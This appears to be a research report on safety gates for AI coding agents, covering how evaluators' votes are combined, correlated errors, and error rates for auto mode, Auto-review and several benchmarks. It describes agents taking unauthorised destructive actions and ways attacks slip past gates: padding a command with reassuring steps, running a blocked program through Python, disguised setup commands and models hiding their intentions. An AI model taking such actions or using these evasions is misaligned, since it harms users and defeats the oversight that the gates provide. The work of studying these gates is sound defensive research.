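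Critics have also questioned the curse itself. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues against treating it as a flaw of collective action that afflicts any kind of agent. This fits the auction remedy, which works without communication if everyone allows for the problem. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his peers with access presumably thought it wrong. But they add that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the curse may have offset an excessive deference to authority in the past. In a gate, Ellsberg's counterpart is a lone evaluator that correctly objects.

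### The case for letting one evaluator decide

Averaging can prevent a lone objection from blocking an action. Suppose five evaluators rate their concern about an action from 0 to 10. If four give it a 1 and the fifth gives it a 10, the average is only 2.8. Unless the gate's blocking threshold is 2.8 or lower, the fifth evaluator can't stop the action alone, however good its evidence.

Gosmar and Dahl's results show how many attacks a majority vote can miss this way. Gemma caught 419 attacks on its own, but a majority vote among the model, the text rules and the behaviour check caught only 158. The text rules recognised none of the attacks that the researchers had graded medium or hard, and almost every conversation was too short for the behaviour check to work. The two weak components outvoted the good one on 261 attacks. False alarms fell from 57 to 23, so the vote missed nearly eight more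 attacks for each false alarm it avoided. The London arbitrators had a similar effect when they overruled the AI's correct flags on mammograms.

The maximum rule is also easier to explain and check. Li and Fithian noted that when the maximum triggers a rejection, the reason is simply that one value was too large. In a gate, a person can therefore trace every block to a named evaluator and examine its score, whereas a block based on a sum may have no single cause. The maximum's threshold is also more reliable when evaluators' scores are correlated. If each pair of the five evaluators had a correlation of 0.5, a sum threshold chosen for independent scores would falsely block about 12% of harmless cases instead of 2%, while the maximum would stay at or below about 2%.

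When a gate sums its evaluators' scores, an attacker can exploit this by surrounding a harmful command with reassuring, ordinary-looking steps. Those steps may lower the scores of the evaluators that cannot detect the harm. If four of these scores drop by one point each, they cancel out four points from the fifth evaluator, which does detect it. Under the maximum rule, the added steps make no difference unless they also lower the fifth evaluator's score.

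## What if the evaluators make the same mistakes?

The maximum rule resists reassuring text only if at least one evaluator detects the harm. If the same text misleads all five, every combining rule lets the action through. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the Swiss cheese model to AI safety. In this model, each protection is a slice with holes, and an accident normally happens only if the holes in every slice line up. Real evaluators tend to make the same mistakes, so their holes tend to line up.

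### Why mistakes coincide

Some harmful cases are harder to recognise than others, and this is enough to make evaluators' errors coincide, even if no evaluator copies another. Suppose half of the harmful deletions are hard to recognise, and every evaluator misses 38% of those and 2% of the easy ones. Each evaluator then misses 20% overall. Two evaluators miss the same deletion 7.2% of the time instead of 4%, and all five miss it 0.4% of the time, about twelve times as often as the independent formula predicts. As Yang notes in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that differences in difficulty are enough to make separately developed programs fail together.

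Knight and Leveson found that programs people had written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes this to similar training, which leads people to make similar mistakes in the same hard places. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, and again found substantial shared failure. Diversity helped, but the programs' failures were still far from independent.

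Language models also learn from much of the same text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known outcomes and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests that overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning on human feedback and similar architectures may explain this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, agree more often when both are wrong. But two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

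More accurate models shared more of their errors in that study, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. It also found that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. So a gate's classifier might accept the mistakes of the agent it checks if both come from the same model family.

Even very different evaluators will make the same mistake if they all lack the same fact. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies of language models that grade medical text. None of the studies assessed whether the judge took account of the patient's own circumstances, such as other illnesses and medicines. Two judges who don't know what else a patient takes may both approve a dangerous prescription, and their agreement would look like accuracy. Likewise, if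 no evaluator knows that the test folder's subfolders point to live files, all of them may approve the command to delete it. They would also all miss an action that never reached them.

### How many votes a panel is worth

The pairwise error correlation, written φ, measures how much more often two evaluators err on the same case than chance would produce. If they miss shares m₁ and m₂ of harmful cases, and both miss a share m₁₂, then

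φ = (m₁₂ − m₁ × m₂) / √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)).

The correlation between two evaluators' errors, φ, is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. If each evaluator misses 20% of harmful cases, both miss the same 4% of harmful cases when φ is 0 and the same 10.4% when φ is 0.4. The same calculation works for false blocks.

To see what φ does to a panel, consider the average of k votes. If each vote's error has variance v and every pair has correlation φ, the average error has variance (v/k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ). An average of n independent votes has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

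n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

For nine judges with φ = 0.391, this is 9 / 4.128, or 2.18. Doubling the panel to 18 judges would raise it only to 2.35, and no number of judges could raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

Those figures for nine judges come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine language models from seven families on three datasets, with 1,000 items from each. On the main dataset, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority answer of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best member. If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. On the other two datasets, the panel was equivalent to 2.35 and 2.48 independent judges, and its best member was more accurate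 than the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items in the main dataset. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one item. Hard cases explain some of this, since 36 of the 51 came from the third of items on which the annotators disagreed most. On 22 of them, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the official answer, so it is debatable whether the judges were wrong. But even on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

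Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on a different task, choosing the better of two responses. Their main bank had ten judges, made by using five small open-weight models with two kinds of prompt each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten votes were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three frontier judges from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were worth only about 1.4 independent ones.

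The frontier judges were still better. Two of them, with error rates of about 8% each and errors correlated at 0.56, are both wrong on about 5% of pairs. Two typical judges from the open-weight bank, with error rates of about 37%, are both wrong on about 18%. Adding another judge helps less as models improve.

Neither study tested a live gate, so applying their figures to gates is an inference. The studies involved classifying sentences or comparing responses, which differs from recognising a destructive command. Both also counted all mistakes together, but a gate's evaluators may share false allowances more or less often than they share false blocks.

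### What shared errors do to each rule

Take the five evaluators with 2% false blocks and 20% false allowances again. Suppose that all five copy a single verdict in 40% of cases and judge independently in the other 60%. The copied verdict is wrong as often as any one evaluator's, so the gate's false-block rate is

0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × (the rate with independent errors),

and the false-allowance rate follows in the same way, with 20% in place of 2%. The pairwise correlation in this example equals the share of copied cases, 0.4, which is close to the average Kohli measured. The five evaluators are then worth 1.9 votes.

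| Combining rule, with 40% of verdicts copied | False-block rate | False-allowance rate |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator alone | 2% | 20% |
| Any-block (one of five) | 6.6% | 8.0% |
| Two of five | 1.0% | 8.4% |
| Three of five | 0.8% | 11.5% |
| Unanimous-block (five of five) | 0.8% | 48% |

Copying raises the any-block rule's misses from 0.03% to 8.0% but lowers its false blocks only from 9.6% to 6.6%. The rule now lets through two fifths as many harmful cases as a single evaluator does, rather than the 1/625 expected if evaluators made mistakes independently. The two-of-five rule misses almost the same share of harmful cases as the any-block rule, with less than a sixth as many false blocks. In 1,000,000 cases with 100 harmful ones, the any-block rule stops about 55,000 more harmless cases than the two-of-five rule and catches 0.4 more harmful ones on average.

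The maximum rule with a shared threshold loses just as much. The unanimous-block rule misses 48% of harmful cases, compared with 67% if the evaluators' errors were independent, because they agree more often, including when they are right.

Any rule that counts these five verdicts will miss at least 8% of harmful cases unless it blocks everything, because all five evaluators clear the case when the copied verdict is a mistaken clearance. Adding evaluators doesn't help if they copy too. With ten instead of five, the any-block rule would still miss 8.0% of harmful cases, but its false-block rate would rise to 11.8%.

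Engineers call a fault that disables several protections at once a common-cause failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) explains that even a fairly small common cause can dominate the combined failure rate when the separate failure rates are low. In the example with five evaluators, copying 5% of verdicts would raise the any-block rule's misses from 0.03% to 1.03%, and 97% of those misses would come from copied verdicts.

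Shared errors also weaken the evidence from a unanimous vote. If the five evaluators were independent, five objections would multiply the odds of harm by about 100 million. With 40% of verdicts copied, they multiply the odds by only about 65. When 1 case in 10,000 is harmful, a case that all five object to has only about a 0.6% chance of being harmful. A weighted rule that adds up the five verdicts as if they were independent would treat the same case as almost certainly harmful.

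### Which kinds of variety help

Using models from several companies helps only a little. In Kohli's panel, judges from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different families, and the most closely correlated pair was Claude and Gemini. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, while asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94. Weighting the judges by accuracy didn't solve the problem either. The best of the stable voting methods Kohli tried recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

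Mixing strong and weak models was more promising. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between frontier and open-weight judges. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones roughly doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel did not always make better decisions, though. On one dataset, its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while the three frontier judges from different companies reached 93.3% by themselves. On a second dataset, the mixed panel did better than any other panel they compared.

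Pairing a language-model judge with a different method seems to reduce shared mistakes more than pairing it with another model. Yang compared a set of 174 fixed text patterns with four language-model judges on 1,119 labelled agent actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. This task is much closer to a gate's work than classifying sentences, although the actions were written for testing. Two of the judges, both versions of Claude, each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. They both missed the same 29 actions, compared with about 6 expected if their errors were independent. The fixed patterns missed more than either judge, 13.4%, but only 7 actions were missed by both the patterns and one of these judges, close to the number expected from independent errors.

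The difference was also large when Yang added a further check to three Claude judges. Together, the three had let through 32 harmful actions, counting an action as stopped only if an evaluator blocked it outright. A GPT-5.5 judge caught 13 of these, while the fixed rules caught 28. Improving one evaluator did not necessarily improve the gate. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the fixed rules' miss rate by a fifth, but it caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through.

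These results probably overstate how well fixed rules work. Yang had developed the rule engine, and two of the three test sets had been used to tune or patch it. On the third, which covered unfamiliar areas such as cloud permissions, the rules missed 53% of harmful actions. On 558 risky scripts from another team, every evaluator missed most cases, and the overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' misses was about halfway between independence and complete overlap. Yang's statistical tests could not establish independence even on the original sets. The tests also included no attacker trying to evade the gate, and one who knew the patterns could write a command that matches none of them. The evidence supports using fixed rules alongside a model, provided the rules cover the harms in question.

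There is less direct evidence on giving evaluators different inputs. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes fixed checks that compare an agent's proposed action with the current contents of a database, which can reveal facts missing from the action's wording. One of its four checks, on whether a cancellation is allowed, accounted for most of the improvement in the agent's task success. This shows that such a check can be useful, but not how far its errors overlap with a model's. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* similarly recommends engineering protections that rely on different measurements, technologies or power supplies. For the test folder, a list of the pointers would add more than a fifth model reading the same command.

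### Measuring errors together

An operator can measure the overlap by running every evaluator on the same labelled cases and counting how many harmful ones get past the combined rule. Pairwise correlations alone are not enough, because groups of evaluators with the same correlations can differ in how often they all miss the same case. In the copied-verdict example, φ is 0.4 and 8.0% of harmful cases get past all five evaluators. If difficulty instead varies smoothly between cases (following a beta distribution), only about 3.9% get past five evaluators with the same miss rates and the same φ.

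The effective number of votes can rise while decisions get worse. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues altered the reference answers so that a group of judges with a shared bias would be wrong together. The effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but only 79% of the decisions with strong agreement were correct. They suggest using about 100 trusted examples to estimate shared errors and choose a voting rule. A gate's operator has to collect harmful examples separately, because 100 random cases would almost certainly contain none.

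A small test can also understate how often evaluators make the same mistake. On one of Yang's sets, no judge missed a harmful action that the rules also missed, but the set had only 129 harmful actions, so the true rate of shared misses between the rules and a given judge could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. The evaluators may also change during the test. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one judge, but the older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of that judge's 112 batches, and in most cases the only sign was a field naming the model. An operator therefore needs to log which model gave each verdict and repeat the measurement when that model changes.

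## How often do gates on AI agents block or allow wrongly?

Published tests of gates on AI coding agents give false-block rates from 0.4% to 32% and false-allowance rates from under 1% to 81%. Most of this spread comes from which actions the testers chose and how many of those actions the gate's evaluators examined. The most complete evidence is on two gates, auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code and Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex.

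### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sorts each action into one of three tiers. It immediately allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file or searching code, and commands the user has permitted in advance. It also lets the agent write and edit files inside the project folder without a check, because developers can review those edits through version control. A classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, file changes elsewhere on the disk and tasks handed to helper agents.

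Auto mode ignores standing permissions that are too broad, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let commands skip the classifier. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of overly broad rules is bound to be incomplete.

The classifier works in two stages. The first stage is instructed to err towards blocking and answers only yes or no. An action it clears runs immediately, while a flagged action goes to the second stage, which reasons step by step about the same input and makes the final decision. Both stages use more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation or switching off logging, along with a list of exceptions and instructions for judging what the user authorised. A separate probe scans web pages, files and command output for planted instructions, but it only adds a warning to what the agent reads.

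According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is the default on every plan from version 2.1.283, so its error rates now affect many people who never chose it.

### What the second stage gives up

Anthropic published error rates for both stages in March 2026. It calls an action "overeager" if the agent was trying to help but took a dangerous step the user had not authorised.

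| Test set | Error measured | After stage one | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False allowances | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | False allowances | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Of the actions that stage one flags, stage two still blocks about 5% of the harmless ones (0.4/8.5), 89% of the overeager ones (83/93.4) and 96% of the synthetic attempts (94.3/98.2). It therefore removes most of the false alarms, but also releases some actions that stage one was right to flag.

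Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how often actions are harmful. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful. Among 1,000,000 actions, stage one alone would block about 85,000 harmless actions and catch 93 of the 100 harmful ones. Both stages together would block about 4,000 harmless actions and catch 83 harmful ones. Stage two therefore allows roughly 7,800 more harmless actions for each additional harmful one it lets through, so it is worth having unless a false allowance is more than about 7,800 times as bad as a false block.

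The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It corresponds to 9 misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The interval for false blocks, based on 40 in 10,000, runs only from about 0.3% to 0.5%. (The 6.6% for stage one doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs.)

The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so even a larger sample collected the same way would miss overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune stage one, so the 6.6% is probably a better result than stage one would get on new cases.

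In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might then overwrite the code's shared history. That action is related to the request but not authorised by it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth the problems it caused elsewhere. It considers the gate a large improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

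### How 0.4% accumulates

A false-block rate of 0.4% applies to each action, but an agent may take hundreds of actions in a session. If errors are independent, the probability of at least one false block in a session with n checked harmless actions is 1 − 0.996ⁿ, or about 8% for 20 actions, 55% for 200 and 86% for 500. With stage one alone, a session with 200 such actions would have 17 false blocks on average, compared with 0.8 under the full gate.

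Real errors probably cluster. For example, the classifier may wrongly block a project's deployment script each time the agent runs it. The average would still be 0.8 false blocks per 200 actions, but fewer sessions would have any and some would have several. The rate per checked action could also be higher than 0.4%, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 actions included ones that auto mode allows without running the classifier.

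The same formula applies to Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a denial. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions would include a denial even if none of those actions were dangerous, so nearly all of Gusto's denials could be wrong.

### The August 2026 tests

Anthropic published three further sets of results on harmful actions when it made auto mode the default on several plans. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The classifier missed 12% of all the attacks before these changes and 7% after.

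Apollo had shared some of those attacks with Anthropic, so a separate set that Anthropic never had is better evidence. On that set, the new classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it started from a 12% miss rate there too, it would have ended near 8%, so most of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not an estimate for real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. Anthropic also gives no false-block rate for the new classifier, which may have caught more attacks partly by blocking more overall.

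The second test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, measured resistance to prompt injection by running 72 attack scenarios ten times against each model. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks was only 0.09%, or two successes in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. The models resisted nearly all the attacks without the gate, so there were very few left for it to stop.

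The ten runs of each scenario are also unlikely to be independent. If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. If the runs of each scenario always succeed or fail together, there are only 72 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 4%. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, not auto mode, so the result is weaker evidence about an attacker who studies the gate itself.

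In the same test, OpenAI's model left far more attacks for its gate, Auto-review, to stop. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time (137 of 720) against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.83% of the time (42 of 720) with Auto-review, so the gate prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Both companies' agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the safeguards in the companies' own browser tools. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

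The software developer Simon Willison responded on his blog in August 2026 that he would like more independent confirmation. He described a malicious software package with instructions for the agent to download model files before running the tests. The download command is itself a program that steals data. He could not see how any version of auto mode would stop it, since the command looks like ordinary setup.

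The third set of results came from real user sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how harmful each session's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged manual-approval sessions.

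Both percentages depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, including 63 with serious unrequested harm, and the systems flag all 63. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions in total, the harmful shares of flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes are equally dangerous. The systems could flag more auto-mode sessions because those sessions are longer and contain more to flag, or because the systems also flag sessions in which the gate stopped a dangerous attempt. If the systems instead flag a smaller share of auto-mode sessions, the comparison understates the gate's benefit.

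Users also choose their mode. Someone working on a live database may prefer to approve each command, which would make manual sessions look worse for reasons unrelated to the reviewer. To settle the matter, Anthropic would need to assign users to modes at random and measure harm per session, or preferably per action, across all sessions.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex normally runs inside a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces. The agent can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands, but it needs permission for anything else, including most network use. Auto-review has a second agent decide whether to grant that permission. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, Trębacz and colleagues report that of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7.

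An approval rate of 99% limits how many false blocks the reviewer could have made, but not how many false allowances. The seven denials could all be correct or all be wrong, so the reviewer falsely blocked between 0% and about 1% of the harmless requests it reviewed. Suppose seven of the 720 requests were harmful. A reviewer that denied exactly those seven would have the same approval rate as one that approved all seven and denied seven harmless requests.

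Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that OpenAI staff had already approved by hand, though staff may have approved some of the rest carelessly. Their other headline figure, 99.93%, includes actions that never left the sandbox. We can't compare either figure with Anthropic's 0.4% without knowing how many easy actions each company counted.

In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer wrongly allowed 9.7% of overeager actions and 0.7% of prompt injections. The injection figure covers attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues also included destructive deletions and data tampering, the miss rate on injections rose to 9.8%. They say the reviewer judged most of the additional cases it missed too minor to stop, and they often agreed. The miss rate on injections is therefore close to 1% or 10%, depending on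 how much harm a case must involve to count.

The 9.7% miss rate is lower than the 17% for Anthropic's auto mode, but the two were measured on different cases. The 17% comes from real sessions. On synthetic sessions, auto mode's classifier missed only 5.7%, though those involved a different kind of harm.

Auto-review also never examines the 93% of actions that stay inside the sandbox. The sandbox limits the damage those actions can do, but an agent can still delete the wrong files in a folder it can write to. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act within the sandbox without being reviewed, or write a request that looks innocent. Their testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

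### An independent test on ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests with a clear general aim but an unclear exact scope. They wrote 128 prompts about deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts varied in how precise the instruction was, how many items it could cover and how much damage a mistake could do. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". A fixed rule defines which job the agent is authorised to cancel, and the system also contains similarly named jobs that it must leave alone.

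Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted the tasks in simulated environments and took 253 actions that changed something. Ji and colleagues counted an action as harmful if it touched anything the user had not authorised.

| Actions | Harmful | Harmful ones allowed | Harmless | Harmless ones blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the classifier examined | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
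| 93 file edits that it never examined | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |

The classifier was more likely to block large operations than small ones aimed at the wrong target. It missed 94.4% of harmful actions when the request named a single item and 77.6% when the request was widest, although the mix of tasks explains part of the difference. It also blocked more when the stakes were higher. On production systems and shared resources, the false allowance rate was 74.7%, compared with 88.1% elsewhere, but the false block rate was 34.8%, compared with 9.2%. This is consistent with a lower threshold for blocking, which reduces false allowances but adds false blocks, rather than better judgement about what the user had authorised.

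With the gate on, the agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely, compared with 38 without it. It safely completed five more tasks that involved restarting services and one fewer that involved deleting stored files.

These results and the 17% that Anthropic reported can both be accurate, because the two tests sampled very different cases. Chance cannot explain the gap, since the confidence interval around 17% stops near 30%. Ji and colleagues placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, so every case depends on exactly what the user agreed to. Anthropic had identified this as the question its classifier most often gets wrong. A miss rate depends on the mix of cases in the test. As a hypothetical example, if 18% of real overeager actions were this difficult, and the classifier missed 70% of those and 5% of the rest, its overall miss rate would be about 17%.

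The test has weaknesses. Ji and colleagues used a language model to label the actions, and a person who checked 50 labels agreed with 44. They found that changing the six disputed labels would hardly alter the overall result. The agent also tended to retry blocked commands one at a time, and each retry counted as another false block, so 31.9% is probably too high an estimate of the share of separate tasks the gate disrupted. The test covered only one model and the classifier as it was in April 2026.

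### What unchecked actions do to the error rate

In this test, 36.8% of actions never reached the classifier because they were file edits inside the project folder, where the simulated systems kept their records. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting stored objects, it edited the file that listed them, and auto mode allowed the edit as routine coding. The agent was using the nearest available tool, and Ji and colleagues saw no sign that it was trying to evade the gate.

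The effect on the error rate depends on coverage, the share of cases that an evaluator sees at all. If the classifier sees a share c of harmful actions and misses a share m of those, the whole gate misses

(1 − c) + c × m.

Here 91 of the 142 harmful actions reached the classifier, so c is 64.1%, and the formula gives the gate a total miss rate of 35.9% + 64.1% × 70.3%, or 81.0%. Even with a perfect classifier, the gate would have missed 35.9% of harmful actions. Halving the classifier's miss rate would have lowered the total only to about 58%.

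A tier that allows actions without checking them is reasonable if those actions are much less likely to be harmful than the rest. In ordinary programming, edits to source code probably are, and checking each one would add delay and false blocks. In this test, however, 55% of the unchecked edits were harmful, compared with 57% of the actions that the classifier examined. The version-control argument also fails when a file controls something live, because restoring the file may not restore a job that the edit cancelled.

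Sending every edit to the classifier would have helped only modestly. If it judged edits as it judged commands, it would have caught about 15 of the 51 harmful ones and blocked about 13 of the 42 harmless ones. The operator could instead check only edits to files that control live systems, but would first have to identify those files.

### Harm that the command does not reveal

An evaluator can examine an action and still lack the fact that makes it harmful. The main example in *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a common pair of commands for clearing out old build files and rebuilding a program. A separate file in the project determines what the commands delete. In one project they remove only the build files, while in another they remove the source code and its history. A classifier that reads only the commands and the conversation cannot tell the two projects apart.

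Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as its classifier, so their results reflect auto mode's design more than Anthropic's own model. Of 682 tasks with built-in dangers, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% with no gate. Of 102 tasks in which a tool hid the harm, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode and 71.6% with no gate. The harm rates also depend on whether the agent tries the dangerous command. The ungated agent ran in a different program from Claude Code, so the gate may not account for the whole difference. Each of the 102 tasks also had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, and auto mode blocked the necessary command in 3.9% of the twins.

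Their own gate, Caper, runs each command in a temporary copy of the project, records what changes, and gives a language model a short report before deciding whether to keep the result. When Caper replaced the built-in classifier inside Claude Code, harmful outcomes fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the tasks with hidden harm and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the others. False blocks on the twins fell from 3.9% to 2.0%.

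Reading the same text more strictly does not achieve this. In the researchers' own program, the model behind Caper blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins when it had the whole conversation but no report of what the command did. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins and 84.3% of the harmful commands. Better evidence reduced both false blocks and false allowances, as it did in the deletion example.

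Trial runs have limits. Caper has to cut the command off from the network during the trial, because nobody can recall a password once it has been sent. A malicious program might also detect the trial and act harmlessly until it runs for real, and Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to their method. But a trial run in a copy that included the pointers would have shown that deleting the test folder would also delete live files.

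### What strict environments cost in completed tasks

An operator can also set fixed rules that stop an agent from reaching certain websites or changing certain files. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much such rules interfere with legitimate work. They ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, with and without a strict policy modelled on company security settings. The policy limited connections to 205 approved domains, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights.

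Under the policy, every agent's success rate fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost of running a task rose by between 16% and 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest rise in cost. Part of the drop in success was unavoidable, because the policy forbade something essential in seven tasks. On the other 82, success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The extra failures were mostly attempts that ran out of time or produced a wrong solution, and agents rarely gave up early.

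About a third of attempts under the strict policy were blocked at least once. Davidovich and colleagues could predict which tasks would suffer by testing whether each task's standard solution still worked under the policy. Success barely changed on tasks where it did, from 73.8% to 71.8%, but fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on tasks where it failed and another route existed. An operator can run the same check on typical jobs before imposing a policy. The study measured only how much the restrictions hinder agents, not how much harm they prevent.

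Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*. They planted attacks in 23 coding tasks and ran six coding agents, all using the same language model, with individual protections switched on and off. The percentages below are shares of automated checks, some of which tested whether the legitimate work succeeded and others whether the attack did.

| Protection | Attack checks that succeeded, off → on | Task checks passed, off → on |
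|---|---|---|
| Blocking network access | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Second model reviews permission requests | 95.6% → 29.2% | 95.4% → 77.1% |

Blocking the network stopped nearly every attack, but it also stopped legitimate work that needed the network, which accounted for 161 of the 162 lost task checks. Banning particular commands improved the agents' results in this test, partly because it stopped some attacks that had spoiled their work by copying a secret key into it. This result depended on the testers knowing which commands to ban.

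The list of allowed commands was less effective than it looks, for a reason similar to the gap in auto mode's coverage. In one case, the gate rejected an unauthorised program, and the agent then ran it through Python, which was on the list. Both the attack and the legitimate task succeeded in full.

The last row of the table is closest to auto mode and Auto-review, but its averages hide large differences between products. Turning on the reviewer cut attack success on Claude Code from 100% to 43.3% and barely changed the share of task checks it passed. On Qwen Code, attack success fell from 90% to zero, but the share of task checks passed also fell, from 94.6% to 50%. Both products used the same reviewing model, so how much a gate reduces task performance also depends on which requests the agent sends to it and how the agent continues after a refusal.

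Every task in that benchmark contained an attack, but most ordinary work does not. An operator who blocks the network loses the completed tasks every day and benefits only when an attack occurs. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, found that it was uncommon for agents to try to cross a boundary, even in tasks designed to tempt them. Three agents worked behind a gate on tasks with planted temptations, such as a powerful access token left beside an expired one. They tried something forbidden in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate blocked every such request. One agent's score on hidden tests in the same study fell from 99.0% to 67.7% because a page of written instructions conflicted with the tasks, not because of the gate.

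## What happens after a block, and do human reviewers help?

The harm from a false block depends on what happens next. If a refusal ends the session, a developer who left an agent running overnight may find in the morning that it stopped within minutes. If the agent can try something else, the same mistake may delay the work by a minute. Anthropic chose the second approach for auto mode and calls it deny-and-continue. The gate sends the agent a refusal instead of the command's output, with an instruction to accept the boundary and look for a safer way.

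### What a second attempt saves

Suppose a false allowance takes 40 hours to repair. If every block leaves the agent idle for an hour until its user returns, the cost rule sets the threshold for blocking at a 2.4% probability of harm. If the agent always finds another way within a minute, the threshold drops to 0.04%, so the gate can be much stricter.

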